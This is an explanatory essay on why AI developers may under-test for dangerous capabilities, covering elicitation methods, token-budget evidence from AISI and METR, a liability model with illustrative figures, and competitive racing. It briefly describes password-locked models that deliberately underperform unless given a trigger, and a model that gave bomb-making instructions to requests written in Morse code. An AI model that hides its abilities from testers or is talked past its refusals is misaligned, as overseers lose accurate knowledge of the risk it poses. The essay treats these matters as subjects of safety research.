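# Why AI developers may test too little for dangerous capabilities, and what could correct it

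## What does a developer decide when it sets its testing effort?

Dangerous-capability testing means finding out, before an AI model is released, what harmful things it can do. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the harm they worry about, such as breaking into a practice computer network or solving the laboratory problems that someone trying to make a biological weapon would get stuck on. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to assessing such risks, and the results influence whether they release a model and with what safeguards. A company that tests also has to decide how much to test, which greatly affects what it finds.

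Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so after training it on an enormous amount of data, the developer has to test it to find out what it has learned. A model may fail at a hard problem when it gets one try and no tools, but may well succeed when it gets twenty tries, a command line and some advice on splitting the problem into steps.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists the usual methods: writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It also lists agent software (often called a scaffold), which lets the model act, look at the result and act again. AISI cites research in which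 such methods improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing in training would have.

This makes a clean test result hard to read. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability, and that settles the matter. If it fails, then either it lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough, and the score is the same in both cases. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, concluded that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". They give the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. (Strictly, that was a hole in the model's refusals and not a new ability, but the lesson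 carries over: nobody had found it in time.)

A model can also score below its ability on a test because someone has told or trained it to. Researchers study this with "password-locked" models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a trigger string. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, as the most widely adopted remedy, and a few correct demonstrations can be enough to restore the hidden ability. A tester who only uses prompts might see only the model's weaker performance.

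Outsiders often can't tell how much effort went into a test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

### What effort consists of

Elicitation effort is the amount of this work that a developer does before release. Weeks of testing are a convenient unit, but each week combines quite different things. A project by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists most of them.

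METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested how much AI models could speed up kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic when an AI model runs. An earlier team had built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for this task. It used very little agent software, spent less than $1 a problem, and got an average speedup of 1.05, or 5%, taking the best result from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. METR put in about four engineer-weeks and built an agent that ran eight attempts in parallel and started new attempts from the more promising old ones. The agent made up to 300 attempts a problem (40 for o1, which cost more), and METR spent up to $35 a problem. With the same three models, the average speedup rose to 1.81.

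METR had also changed the test, removing 45 faulty tasks and adding 14 harder ones, so the two figures are not fully comparable. It attributes the difference mainly to the agent software and the prompts. METR then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions and found that this closed almost all of its gap to a newer model, o3-mini, on the 14 new tasks, though the sample was small. METR cares about fast kernels because AI systems that speed up AI research are among the things companies monitor under their safety policies.

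Testing effort includes expert time, computing, fine-tuning, agent software and the number of attempts. It also includes calendar time, which a developer cannot always shorten by spending more money. Someone has to read the transcripts, work out whether the model or the test was at fault, fix the test and run it again. When METR (2026) compared agent programs on its own tasks, manual inspection found correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained a stray space or line break. Without this inspection, those answers would have been recorded as things the model could not do.

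The quality of testing matters as much as the quantity. In an older set of experiments, METR (2024) found that GPT-4 did noticeably worse in two publicly available agent programs than in METR's own very simple one. A careless month of testing may reveal less than a careful week, so comparisons of effort in weeks have to hold quality fixed.

### What more effort finds

The most systematic evidence comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) took six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and, without changing the models themselves, varied how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) each could use on a problem. They let each model work far past the usual cut-off, summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and submit answers repeatedly. Each model made five attempts per problem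 with feedback on correctness and five without.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
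| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains at the top of the table are small partly because testers already give software tasks large budgets, so the comparison starts from a high budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench seems to have truly plateaued, since more than six hundred times the budget barely improved the results. The two large gains are averages of widely varying results (give or take 11.0 points for FrontierMath and 10.4 for the other), and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

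Cyberattack skills matter more here, and on these the models did not reach a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data for ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens per task. The threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, but the extra tokens greatly changed the headline estimate. AISI expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have reported a much less worrying model. In these runs the model learned whether each attempt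 had worked, as a real attacker usually does.

How do the returns fall off? AISI and the security company Irregular ran a joint study in March 2026, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols, with S for the success rate and B for the budget,

S ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

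where b is the gain per doubling. The gain from one more token is then proportional to 1/B, so it halves whenever the budget doubles, and it never reaches zero. (The formula has to break down somewhere, since no success rate can pass 100%.) AISI offers a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points each. On such a curve, going from 2 to 4 million tokens buys about 5 points, and going from 50 to 100 million buys another 5 at twenty-five times the extra cost.

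The computing for one attempt is still cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. The total cost grows because a reliable estimate needs several attempts at each of many tasks.

There is good evidence on the other side from METR, which has twice tried to get more out of models and gained little. In its 2024 experiments, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after its initial training raised success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own further work on prompts, tools and answer selection added only 8, which was not statistically significant. In 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the agent programs that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, and compared them with its own general-purpose programs. Claude Code did better than METR's program in 50.7% of random redraws of the data, or about half,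 and Codex did better in 14.5%. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed a preliminary estimate.

These findings can be reconciled, because the point at which extra tokens stop raising scores seems to depend on the kind of task, even for a single model. Extra tokens did little for Opus 4.5 on METR's mostly software tasks, but on AISI's break-in tasks it was one of the ten models whose scores were still climbing at 50 million tokens. That point has probably moved over time as well. GPT-4's scores in METR's 2024 experiments had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of AISI's later cap, although those tasks were easier. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which a tester could safely stop, but has not yet done so. A developer that fixes its testing budget in advance therefore has to guess how much further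 scores would rise with a larger one.

### Who decides, and who bears the loss

The developer makes that guess. Outsiders take part, but largely on terms the developer sets. Anthropic gave AISI a version of its Mythos Preview model to test. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In the 2024 experiments, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own interface, and it thought full access might have given substantially stronger results.

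The test results then inform decisions about safeguards and release. Song and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which companies and regulators set risk thresholds, often in terms of test scores, and crossing one calls for action. A model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks might need stronger filters and monitoring, or might have to stay unreleased. A model that scores below the threshold is released with lighter safeguards, even if the score is low only because the testing was weak. Testing effort also affects timing, since a week of testing that cannot overlap with other work delays the release by a week.

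After release, other people, some of them malicious, continue to elicit capabilities from the model, with no time limit. AISI points out that the price of a token keeps falling, so an attack that is too expensive to attempt in the month of release may be affordable a year later. A missed capability is one that the model already had at release but that testing had not revealed.

A developer can compare more testing with less by using expected loss, the standard measure of a harm that may never happen. It is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage through a dangerous capability that testing missed, and that its developer would pay $1 billion of that.

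Everyone's expected loss: 2% × $5 billion = $100 million.

The developer's share: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million.

The other $80 million is an externality, a cost to others who had no part in the decision. They might be hospitals whose computers stop working, or the patients there.

The law partly determines how the loss is divided. Under strict liability, a developer would owe damages for any harm it caused, even if it had tested thoroughly. Under negligence, it would owe damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care, which here means testing less than a reasonable developer would have. That standard is hard to apply while nobody knows at what point more testing adds little.

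Whatever the rule, the developer chooses the testing effort but bears only some of the consequences. It pays for the testers and the computing, and loses sales while the release is delayed. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of harm in the illustrative example from 2% to 1%. Before subtracting the cost of that month, the reduction is worth $50 million to everyone together, but only $10 million of that goes to the developer.

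## How far apart are the developer's best effort and society's?

If that extra month cost $30 million, again an illustrative figure, it would be worth the money for society as a whole but not for the developer, which would release the model without it.

A real developer can stop testing at any point. Finding the best point, for the developer or for society, requires knowing how the chance of missing a danger falls as testing continues. The teaching model below was built for this question from standard accident economics. Nobody has fitted it to a real company, and all its figures are illustrative.

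Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard account of how much care to take. Someone who might cause an accident spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less and less, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Here the care is testing, and the accident is the release of a model whose danger the testers missed.

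### The loss from t weeks of testing

Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability q. The developer tests it for t weeks, and each week costs C. If the model is dangerous, the chance that t weeks of testing miss the danger is e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how fast the testing works. A miss costs H. If the testers find the danger, the developer deals with it and no harm follows. The expected loss is then

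L(t) = C·t + q·e^(−kt)·H

With k = 0.5 a week, the chance of a miss is 61% after one week, 37% after two, 14% after four and 2% after eight. Each week cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion.

This curve comes from hunting submarines. Search theory began in a US Navy research group during the Second World War, as Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. Koopman (1956), in *Target Detection*, treated a lookout's successive glimpses of the sea as essentially independent trials. If each glimpse has the same small chance of spotting the submarine, regardless of the earlier ones, the chance that they all miss shrinks exponentially as the glimpses add up. According to *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), a paper on underwater robots, the exponential model has since become a fundamental framework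 for work on search. The teaching model makes the strong assumption that weeks of elicitation work like hours of looking at the sea.

A little more testing costs C a week. It also lowers the expected harm, at a rate of k·q·e^(−kt)·H a week. That saving is largest at the start and shrinks as t grows, so it pays to go on until the saving has fallen to the cost:

k·q·e^(−kt)·H = C

Solving for t gives the best effort:

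t* = (1/k)·ln(kqH/C)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. If kqH is at most C, even the first hour of testing costs at least as much as it saves, so the best effort is zero.

The best effort grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so it rises slowly. With k = 0.5, doubling H adds 1.39 weeks of testing, whether H started at $1 billion or $100 billion, provided some testing was already worthwhile.

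### Two versions of the loss

Society and the developer face the same q and the same k, but different harms and different weekly costs.

For society, the harm H_S is all of H. The weekly cost is C_S = c + d_S, where c is the cost of the testing itself and d_S is what society loses when the release is delayed by a week.

The developer's weekly cost is C_P = c + d_P, where d_P is its own loss from the delay. Its share of the harm is H_P = λ·min(H, A), where λ (lambda) is the chance that it has to pay at all and A is its assets. The formula uses the smaller of H and A because the developer cannot pay out more than it owns.

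Shavell mentions two ordinary reasons why λ may be below 100%. Harm can be hard to trace to its source, and some victims don't sue because suing costs too much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that AI companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This loss is part of d_P.

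The two loss functions are therefore

Social loss: L_S(t) = (c + d_S)·t + q·e^(−kt)·H

Private loss: L_P(t) = (c + d_P)·t + q·e^(−kt)·λ·min(H, A)

If the developer always had to pay for the harm it caused, could afford to pay in full, and lost as much from delay as society did, its objective function would be the same as society's. A developer that cared only about its own money would then test exactly as much as society would want. This is Shavell's basic result for strict liability.

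Otherwise the two best efforts differ. When both are above zero, the gap is

t_S − t_P = (1/k)·ln[(H_S/C_S) ÷ (H_P/C_P)]

So the developer tests too little exactly when H_P/C_P is smaller than H_S/C_S, unless society's best is zero, in which case the developer can't fall short of it. Each ratio is the harm that side has at stake for every dollar a week of testing costs it. A developer that bears half the harm and half the weekly cost tests the right amount. One that bears a tenth of the harm but only a twentieth of the weekly cost tests too much.

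In other recent models, a shortfall follows more directly. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm decides how widely to deploy AI that might expose it to a security breach. When outsiders bear part of the loss, the firm deploys at least as widely as would be best for society, and usually more so. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that whenever liability is imperfect, companies put too little effort into verifying what their AI systems do. The condition above does not always imply a shortfall, because a developer may also bear less than its share of the cost of delay.

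### An illustrative example

Suppose the new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a missed danger would cause $100 billion of harm. The developer has $20 billion in assets and a 20% chance of having to pay. Testing costs $1 million a week, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million and society $20 million.

| Illustrative example | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | $100 billion | 20% × $20 billion = $4 billion |
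| Weekly cost | $21 million | $51 million |
| Best effort | 9.56 weeks | 1.35 weeks |
| Chance of missing the danger, if present | 0.84% | 51% |
| Total social loss at that effort | $243 million | $2,578 million |

With amounts in millions of dollars, kqH in the formula is 0.5 × 5% × 100,000 = 2,500 for society and 0.5 × 5% × 4,000 = 100 for the developer. Society's best effort is therefore 2 × ln(2,500/21) = 9.56 weeks, and the developer's is 2 × ln(100/51) = 1.35 weeks.

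When the developer stops testing, society bears $28 million in testing and delay costs and $2,550 million in expected harm. One more week of testing would reduce that harm by about $1,003 million and cost society $21 million. The developer stops because the extra week would cost it $51 million but reduce its own expected payments by only $40 million.

A clean result at this point also gives little reassurance. If 1.35 weeks of testing find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5% to 2.6%. After 9.56 weeks of testing with no findings, it would be about 0.04%.

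Where do the 8.2 missing weeks come from? Society has about 61 times as much harm at stake per dollar of weekly cost as the developer does, and 61 is roughly 5 × 5 × 2.4. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

- 2 × ln(5) = 3.2 weeks, because the developer has only one chance in five of being charged for the harm
- 2 × ln(5) = 3.2 weeks, because its assets would cover only a fifth of the harm
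- 2 × ln(51/21) = 1.8 weeks, because delay costs it more than it costs society

The gap in weeks splits among the causes in the same way whatever order they are removed in. The social loss doesn't divide as neatly, because the early weeks of testing find the most. If the developer were certain to pay, up to the limit of its assets, it would test for 4.57 weeks. That would close well under half of the gap in weeks but cut total social loss from $2,578 million to $606 million.

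The developer spends a large share of its own expected loss on testing and delay: $69 million of $200 million, or 34%. With an exponential curve, it never pays to spend more than 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%. The Gordon–Loeb model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its information has a similar ceiling. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a paper on that model, notes that the 37% rule can fail for other curves, and that a later version separates a firm's private losses from the losses of others, much as the two loss functions do here. Society's best plan costs more, $201 million, but this is only 4% of the $5 billion of harm that society would expect with no testing.

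The developer's effort can also fall to zero. In the illustrative example, it stops testing once its share of the harm drops below $2.04 billion, about 2% of the total. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, verification falls to zero only as the share of harm that companies bear approaches zero. In the teaching model, testing stops while the developer still bears some of the harm, because even the first day of testing delays the release. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, likewise found that under strict liability an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

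### When would a developer test too much?

With the illustrative figures, 1.35 weeks of testing would be too much only if a week of delay cost society more than $1.27 billion. Suppose instead that a miss would do only $10 billion of harm, which the developer would certainly have to pay in full. Suppose also that many people badly want the model, so a week's delay costs society $200 million and the developer still $50 million. The developer's best testing time is now 3.18 weeks, and society's is 0.44. The developer holds back a useful model because it would pay for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit.

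A developer can also test too much if it stands to lose more than the harm it causes. Shavell shows that under strict liability, damages that exceed the harm lead to excessive care. A scandal that drove away customers would have the same effect if the developer lost more than the victims did.

How much customers reward safety depends on who gets hurt. Shavell finds that when the victims are a firm's own customers and can see how risky its product is, the firm takes the right amount of care even without liability, because customers pay less for a risky product. This does little to protect outsiders, such as a hospital that never bought anything from the developer but loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

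*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this kind of market pressure in a model where one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI as a chatbot. These firms bear the cost when, for example, the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, partly because a firm that cuts its own costs gains at its rivals' expense. This doesn't show that they invest more than is good for society, because the benchmark is industry profit. The provider may invest too little even for the welfare of the whole market, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies better to ordinary chatbot errors than to dangerous capabilities.

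### How much depends on the assumptions?

Many of the simplifications enter both loss functions in the same way. They can change the size of the gap a great deal, but they can't turn too little testing into too much. To see why, divide the loss by C and write m(t) for the chance of a miss after t weeks:

L(t)/C = t + q·(H/C)·m(t)

The party with the larger H/C gives more weight to a miss relative to a week of testing. That party therefore wants at least as much testing as the other, whatever the shape of m(t), as long as more testing doesn't make a miss more likely. Only a difference between society and the developer can change which of them wants more testing.

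The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the illustrative example alone.

| Change to the illustrative example | Society's best (weeks) | Developer's best (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.56 | 1.35 |
| Testing works half as fast (k = 0.25) | 16.35 | 0 |
| Testing works twice as fast (k = 1) | 5.47 | 1.37 |
| Chance of a miss falls as 1/(1 + 0.5t) | 19.82 | 0.80 |
| q is 1% | 6.34 | 0 |
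| H is $1 trillion | 14.16 | 1.35 |
| H is $10 billion nine times in ten, otherwise $910 billion | 9.56 | 0.15 |
| One danger in five gets through whatever the testers do | 9.11 | 0.90 |

#### Are weeks of testing independent?

The exponential curve is probably the weakest part of the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined a similar curve using data on language models that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaged over all the problems it fell much more slowly, as a power law. A few problems that the language models almost never solved were enough to cause this, because they were nearly all that remained once the easier ones had been solved.

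Nobody knows beforehand whether an unknown danger is easy or hard to find, so the chance of missing it is an average over both cases. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. The average k is still 0.5, but the chance of a miss after ten weeks is 30%, compared with 0.7% for a constant k of 0.5. The curve 1/(1 + 0.5t) in the table is a smoother version of this average. It falls as fast as the exponential at first and then flattens. With this curve, society should test for about twice as long as with the exponential, while the developer, which already stopped early, stops even earlier. AISI's finding that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points also fits a slow curve better than an exponential one.

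Testers can easily stop too soon when a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that decides when an evaluation has run for long enough. To correct for this problem, the software treats its margin of error as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so it keeps testing for longer.

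Some further testing finds almost nothing. A week spent repeating a failed approach, for example, is not an independent glimpse of what a model can do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. Larger budgets raised success on the attack tasks, though very unevenly, and brought no meaningful improvement in defence, where the extra money often paid for more database queries after the agent had already missed the crucial clue. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which a much larger token budget barely helped one of the models on practice hacking problems.

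In the extreme case, the methods in use never reveal some dangers, as can happen with a password-locked model. If that is true of one danger in five, the developer's and society's best efforts both fall by 0.45 weeks, so the gap between them doesn't change. But $1 billion of expected harm remains however long the developer tests with those methods.

#### Does anyone know q?

The model takes the 5% as given, but in reality it would be a guess. The guess matters most for whether the developer tests at all. With the illustrative figures, testing is worthwhile for society when q is above 0.042%, but for the developer only when q is above 2.55%. Between those two values, the developer would choose not to test even though some testing would be worthwhile for society.

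The developer and society may also disagree about q, the probability of danger. A developer that is more optimistic than society tests even less. A very worried developer could in principle test too much, but here it would have to think the danger 61 times as likely as society does. That is impossible if society's estimate is 5%, because the developer's would have to exceed 100%.

Testers also need to guess where the danger is. Suppose they think that a danger, if there is one, is four times as likely to involve hacking as biology, and that testing works equally fast in both areas. Under Hong's search rule, they should test only for hacking until it is no longer the likelier danger, which takes 2.8 weeks, and then divide their time equally between the two. On the illustrative figures, the developer gives up after 0.9 weeks, so it never looks at biology. It believes it had a 29% chance of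 catching a danger, but if the danger was in biology, its true chance was zero. Hong proves that the true and believed chances both approach 100% as a search goes on, so a bad guess does the most damage in a short search.

The formula also fixes the number of weeks in advance, whereas a sensible tester would stop once they found the danger and lower q after each week they didn't. This makes little difference here. The developer would be willing to test for up to 1.40 weeks, and society for up to 9.66.

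#### What if the harm is not a fixed amount?

Once H exceeds the developer's assets, others bear any further harm. In the table, raising H to $1 trillion adds 4.6 weeks to society's best effort but leaves the developer's unchanged.

Uncertainty about H widens the gap even if the average harm stays at $100 billion. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm is $10 billion and a 10% chance that it is $910 billion. The developer would owe $10 billion in the first case and lose its $20 billion in the second, an average loss of $11 billion before allowing for the chance that it escapes liability. Its best effort falls to 0.15 weeks, or about a day.

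The harm also depends on how many people use the model. A response a model gives once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test queries, but is almost certain to appear in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate from test queries how such risks grow with use. The estimate relies on the assumption that the queries people send after release resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when some users are trying to cause harm.

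The calculation breaks down if the harm is human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that liability is then useless, because nobody would be left to pay it. This makes λ zero, so the developer has no legal incentive to test. Its owners presumably want to stay alive, but their lives are only a few of the billions at risk. Society's best effort would depend entirely on the value given to H, and would rise without limit as that value grew.

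#### What if the developer is afraid of risk?

In the model, a 5% chance of losing $20 billion is equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. Risk-averse people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that risk, so this is one assumption that could change whether the developer tests too little or too much. Shavell expects a risk-averse injurer who can just afford to pay for the harm to take more than the efficient level of care. A risk-averse developer facing full liability for a modest harm might therefore test too much.

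The illustrative developer is far from that point. To choose 9.56 weeks, it would have to treat its $4 billion share as if it were $243 billion. Society may also be risk-averse, since a $100 billion disaster would ruin many of its victims. If society weighed the harm at twice its dollar value, its best effort would rise by 1.39 weeks.

#### Does finding a danger prevent the harm?

The model assumes that once testers find a danger, the developer removes it completely and at no cost. If fixes fail one time in five, the result is the same as in the last row of the table, where the developer and society both test slightly less and the gap stays the same. But if fixing the problem costs money or keeps the AI model off the market, a discovery is worth less to the developer than the $4 billion it saves. If that cost is large enough, even free testing isn't worthwhile for the developer. If holding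 the AI model back cost society more than it cost the developer, the shortfall in testing could instead shrink, because testing would be worth less to society. In the illustrative example, this could turn too little testing into too much only if holding back a dangerous model cost society nearly as much as the $100 billion of harm.

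## What does a week of testing cost the developer, and what does it cost society?

In the illustrative example, a week of testing costs the developer $51 million and society $21 million. Only $1 million of each figure is for the testing itself. The rest is the cost of delay, as the developer loses revenue and perhaps ground to its rivals, and users wait another week for a better model.

Computing may be only a small part of that $1 million. At the prices AISI paid, ten attempts at each of its 71 break-in tasks would cost about $7,000. Skilled people and laboratory trials cost far more. But the developer stops testing mainly because of the delay. If someone else paid the whole $1 million a week in the example, the amount of testing that is best for the developer would rise only from 1.35 weeks to 1.39.

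### Who gains when a release is late?

Suppose a week's delay costs the developer d_P in profit. It costs users U, the benefit they would have had from the new model beyond what they paid for it. It also gives rivals R in extra profit, from customers who would otherwise have gone to the developer. Society's cost of delay is then

d_S = d_P + U − R

When a customer signs up with a rival, the developer loses the profit but society doesn't, because the rival earns it instead. Delay therefore costs the developer more than it costs society exactly when rivals' gain, R, is larger than users' loss, U. The illustrative costs of $50 million to the developer and $20 million to society would fit rivals gaining $40 million and users losing $10 million. Some customers may stay with the rival for years, which increases both the developer's cost, d_P, and R.

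Without rivals, R is zero, and delay costs society more than it costs the developer. The difference depends on what share of a model's value the developer captures.

The closest estimate for AI comes from surveys of chatbot users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of US adults how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 and the median only $11.40, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the value. For 2024, Collis put the benefit to US users, beyond what they paid, at $97 billion and the companies' US revenue at about $7 billion, which means the companies took in about 7% of the total value. They kept less than that, because revenue also has to cover costs. Revenue has grown a great deal since 2024, so the companies' share may have grown too.

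At 7%, a delay that cost a developer without rivals $50 million would cost society about $743 million. In the illustrative example, the best amount of testing for society would fall from 9.56 weeks to 2.42, but the developer's 1.35 weeks would still be too little.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a similar condition from a different model. In it, a single firm can release an AI system now, or test it for one period and release it only if the test finds nothing wrong. From society's point of view, the firm releases too soon if the share of the harm it would pay for is smaller than the share of the benefit it captures. A firm that captures 7% of the benefit would release too soon if it expected to pay for less than 7% of the harm. The developer in the illustrative example expects to pay for 4%.

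The $743 million is probably too high for a single release. *What is Generative AI Worth?* puts the benefit of all chatbots to US consumers at $172 billion a year in March 2026, or $3.3 billion a week. A delayed release doesn't take any of the existing chatbots away. To be worth $743 million a week to US consumers and the developer together, one new model would have to raise the value of the lot by about a fifth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, an update to the survey, also found that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, though developers went on releasing stronger models. (The surveys can't show what a better model would be worth to, say, medical research, where a week might matter more.)

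### How competition makes waiting expensive

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early account of how competition affects this choice. All three were then at OpenAI. The first company to release a product can win customers who later find it a nuisance to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. If one company speeds up by cutting its safety work, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and her co-authors think this could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

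The paper doesn't claim that a race to the bottom on safety is inevitable. A company that comes second can copy the leader, learn more about the market and see what regulators do, and some of the research the paper cites finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. The paper also discusses why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

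The teaching model gives a similar result. Doubling the developer's weekly cost shortens its optimal testing time by 1.39 weeks, if that time was at least 1.39 weeks to begin with. A developer that bore the full harm would still test for a good while, but the illustrative developer, which would otherwise test for only 1.35 weeks, would stop testing altogether.

#### A race between two firms

Choi and colleagues also model two competing firms. Each firm either releases its system at once or spends a period testing it first. If a system turns out to be unsafe after release, the firm pays damages and withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other releases its own.

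The simplest case has perfect testing. Choi and colleagues assume that an untested release loses money on average in the first period. Two firms acting together would therefore always test, because going first only moves customers from one firm to the other and adds nothing to their joint profit. A firm acting alone compares two amounts:

Expected loss from releasing untested: p·L − (1 − p)

Gain from being first: δ·s·(k − ½)

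Here p is the chance that a system is unsafe, and L is the damages, in multiples of a safe system's profit in one period. s is the chance that both systems are safe, k is the early firm's later market share, and δ is the weight the firm gives to the second period.

If the gain is larger than the loss, both firms skip the test, whatever each expects the other to do. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms test. If it is between half the loss and the full loss, a firm skips the test only if it expects its rival to, because two firms that release together split the market and each bear half the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and the two firms would be better off if both tested.

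In an illustrative case, each system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, damages are 22 times a period's profit, and both periods count equally. The expected loss is 0.05 × 22 − 0.95 = 0.15. Both firms skip the test if the firm that goes first would keep more than about 67% of the market, and both test if it would keep less than about 58%. A moderate advantage from going first is therefore enough to make both firms skip a perfect test that they would both prefer to run.

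Competition can also make firms too slow to release. When two systems probably share the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that too few firms may then release early, even if the only goal is to maximize the firms' joint profit. This delay matters less when a missed danger would do severe harm, because the second firm can learn of the danger only after someone has been harmed.

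#### Do rivals restrain each other?

Other models vary the number of firms and what they stand to lose. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. When the same total resources are split among more firms, spending shifts from safety to speed. With enough firms, the race continues even though each firm expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster ends both firms' profits, so one firm's caution also protects the other. But the two can't sustain an agreement to slow down when the risk is low enough. Firms would have even less reason to hold back over a typical missed capability, since an attack on a hospital with one company's model might not reduce its rival's profits.

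*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what one company achieves by slowing down alone. In its illustrative model, three competing companies pass through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition to match it. The more useful result is that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

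Gan also tries to separate the effect of the prize for winning from that of the externality. If the companies no longer competed for the prize but still ignored the risk to each other, the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule would shrink by over 90%, assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, or by 69%, assuming a 25% chance. The prize accounts for less of the difference if the externality is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second. These figures concern the speed of development, not weeks of testing, but both depend on the same d_P.

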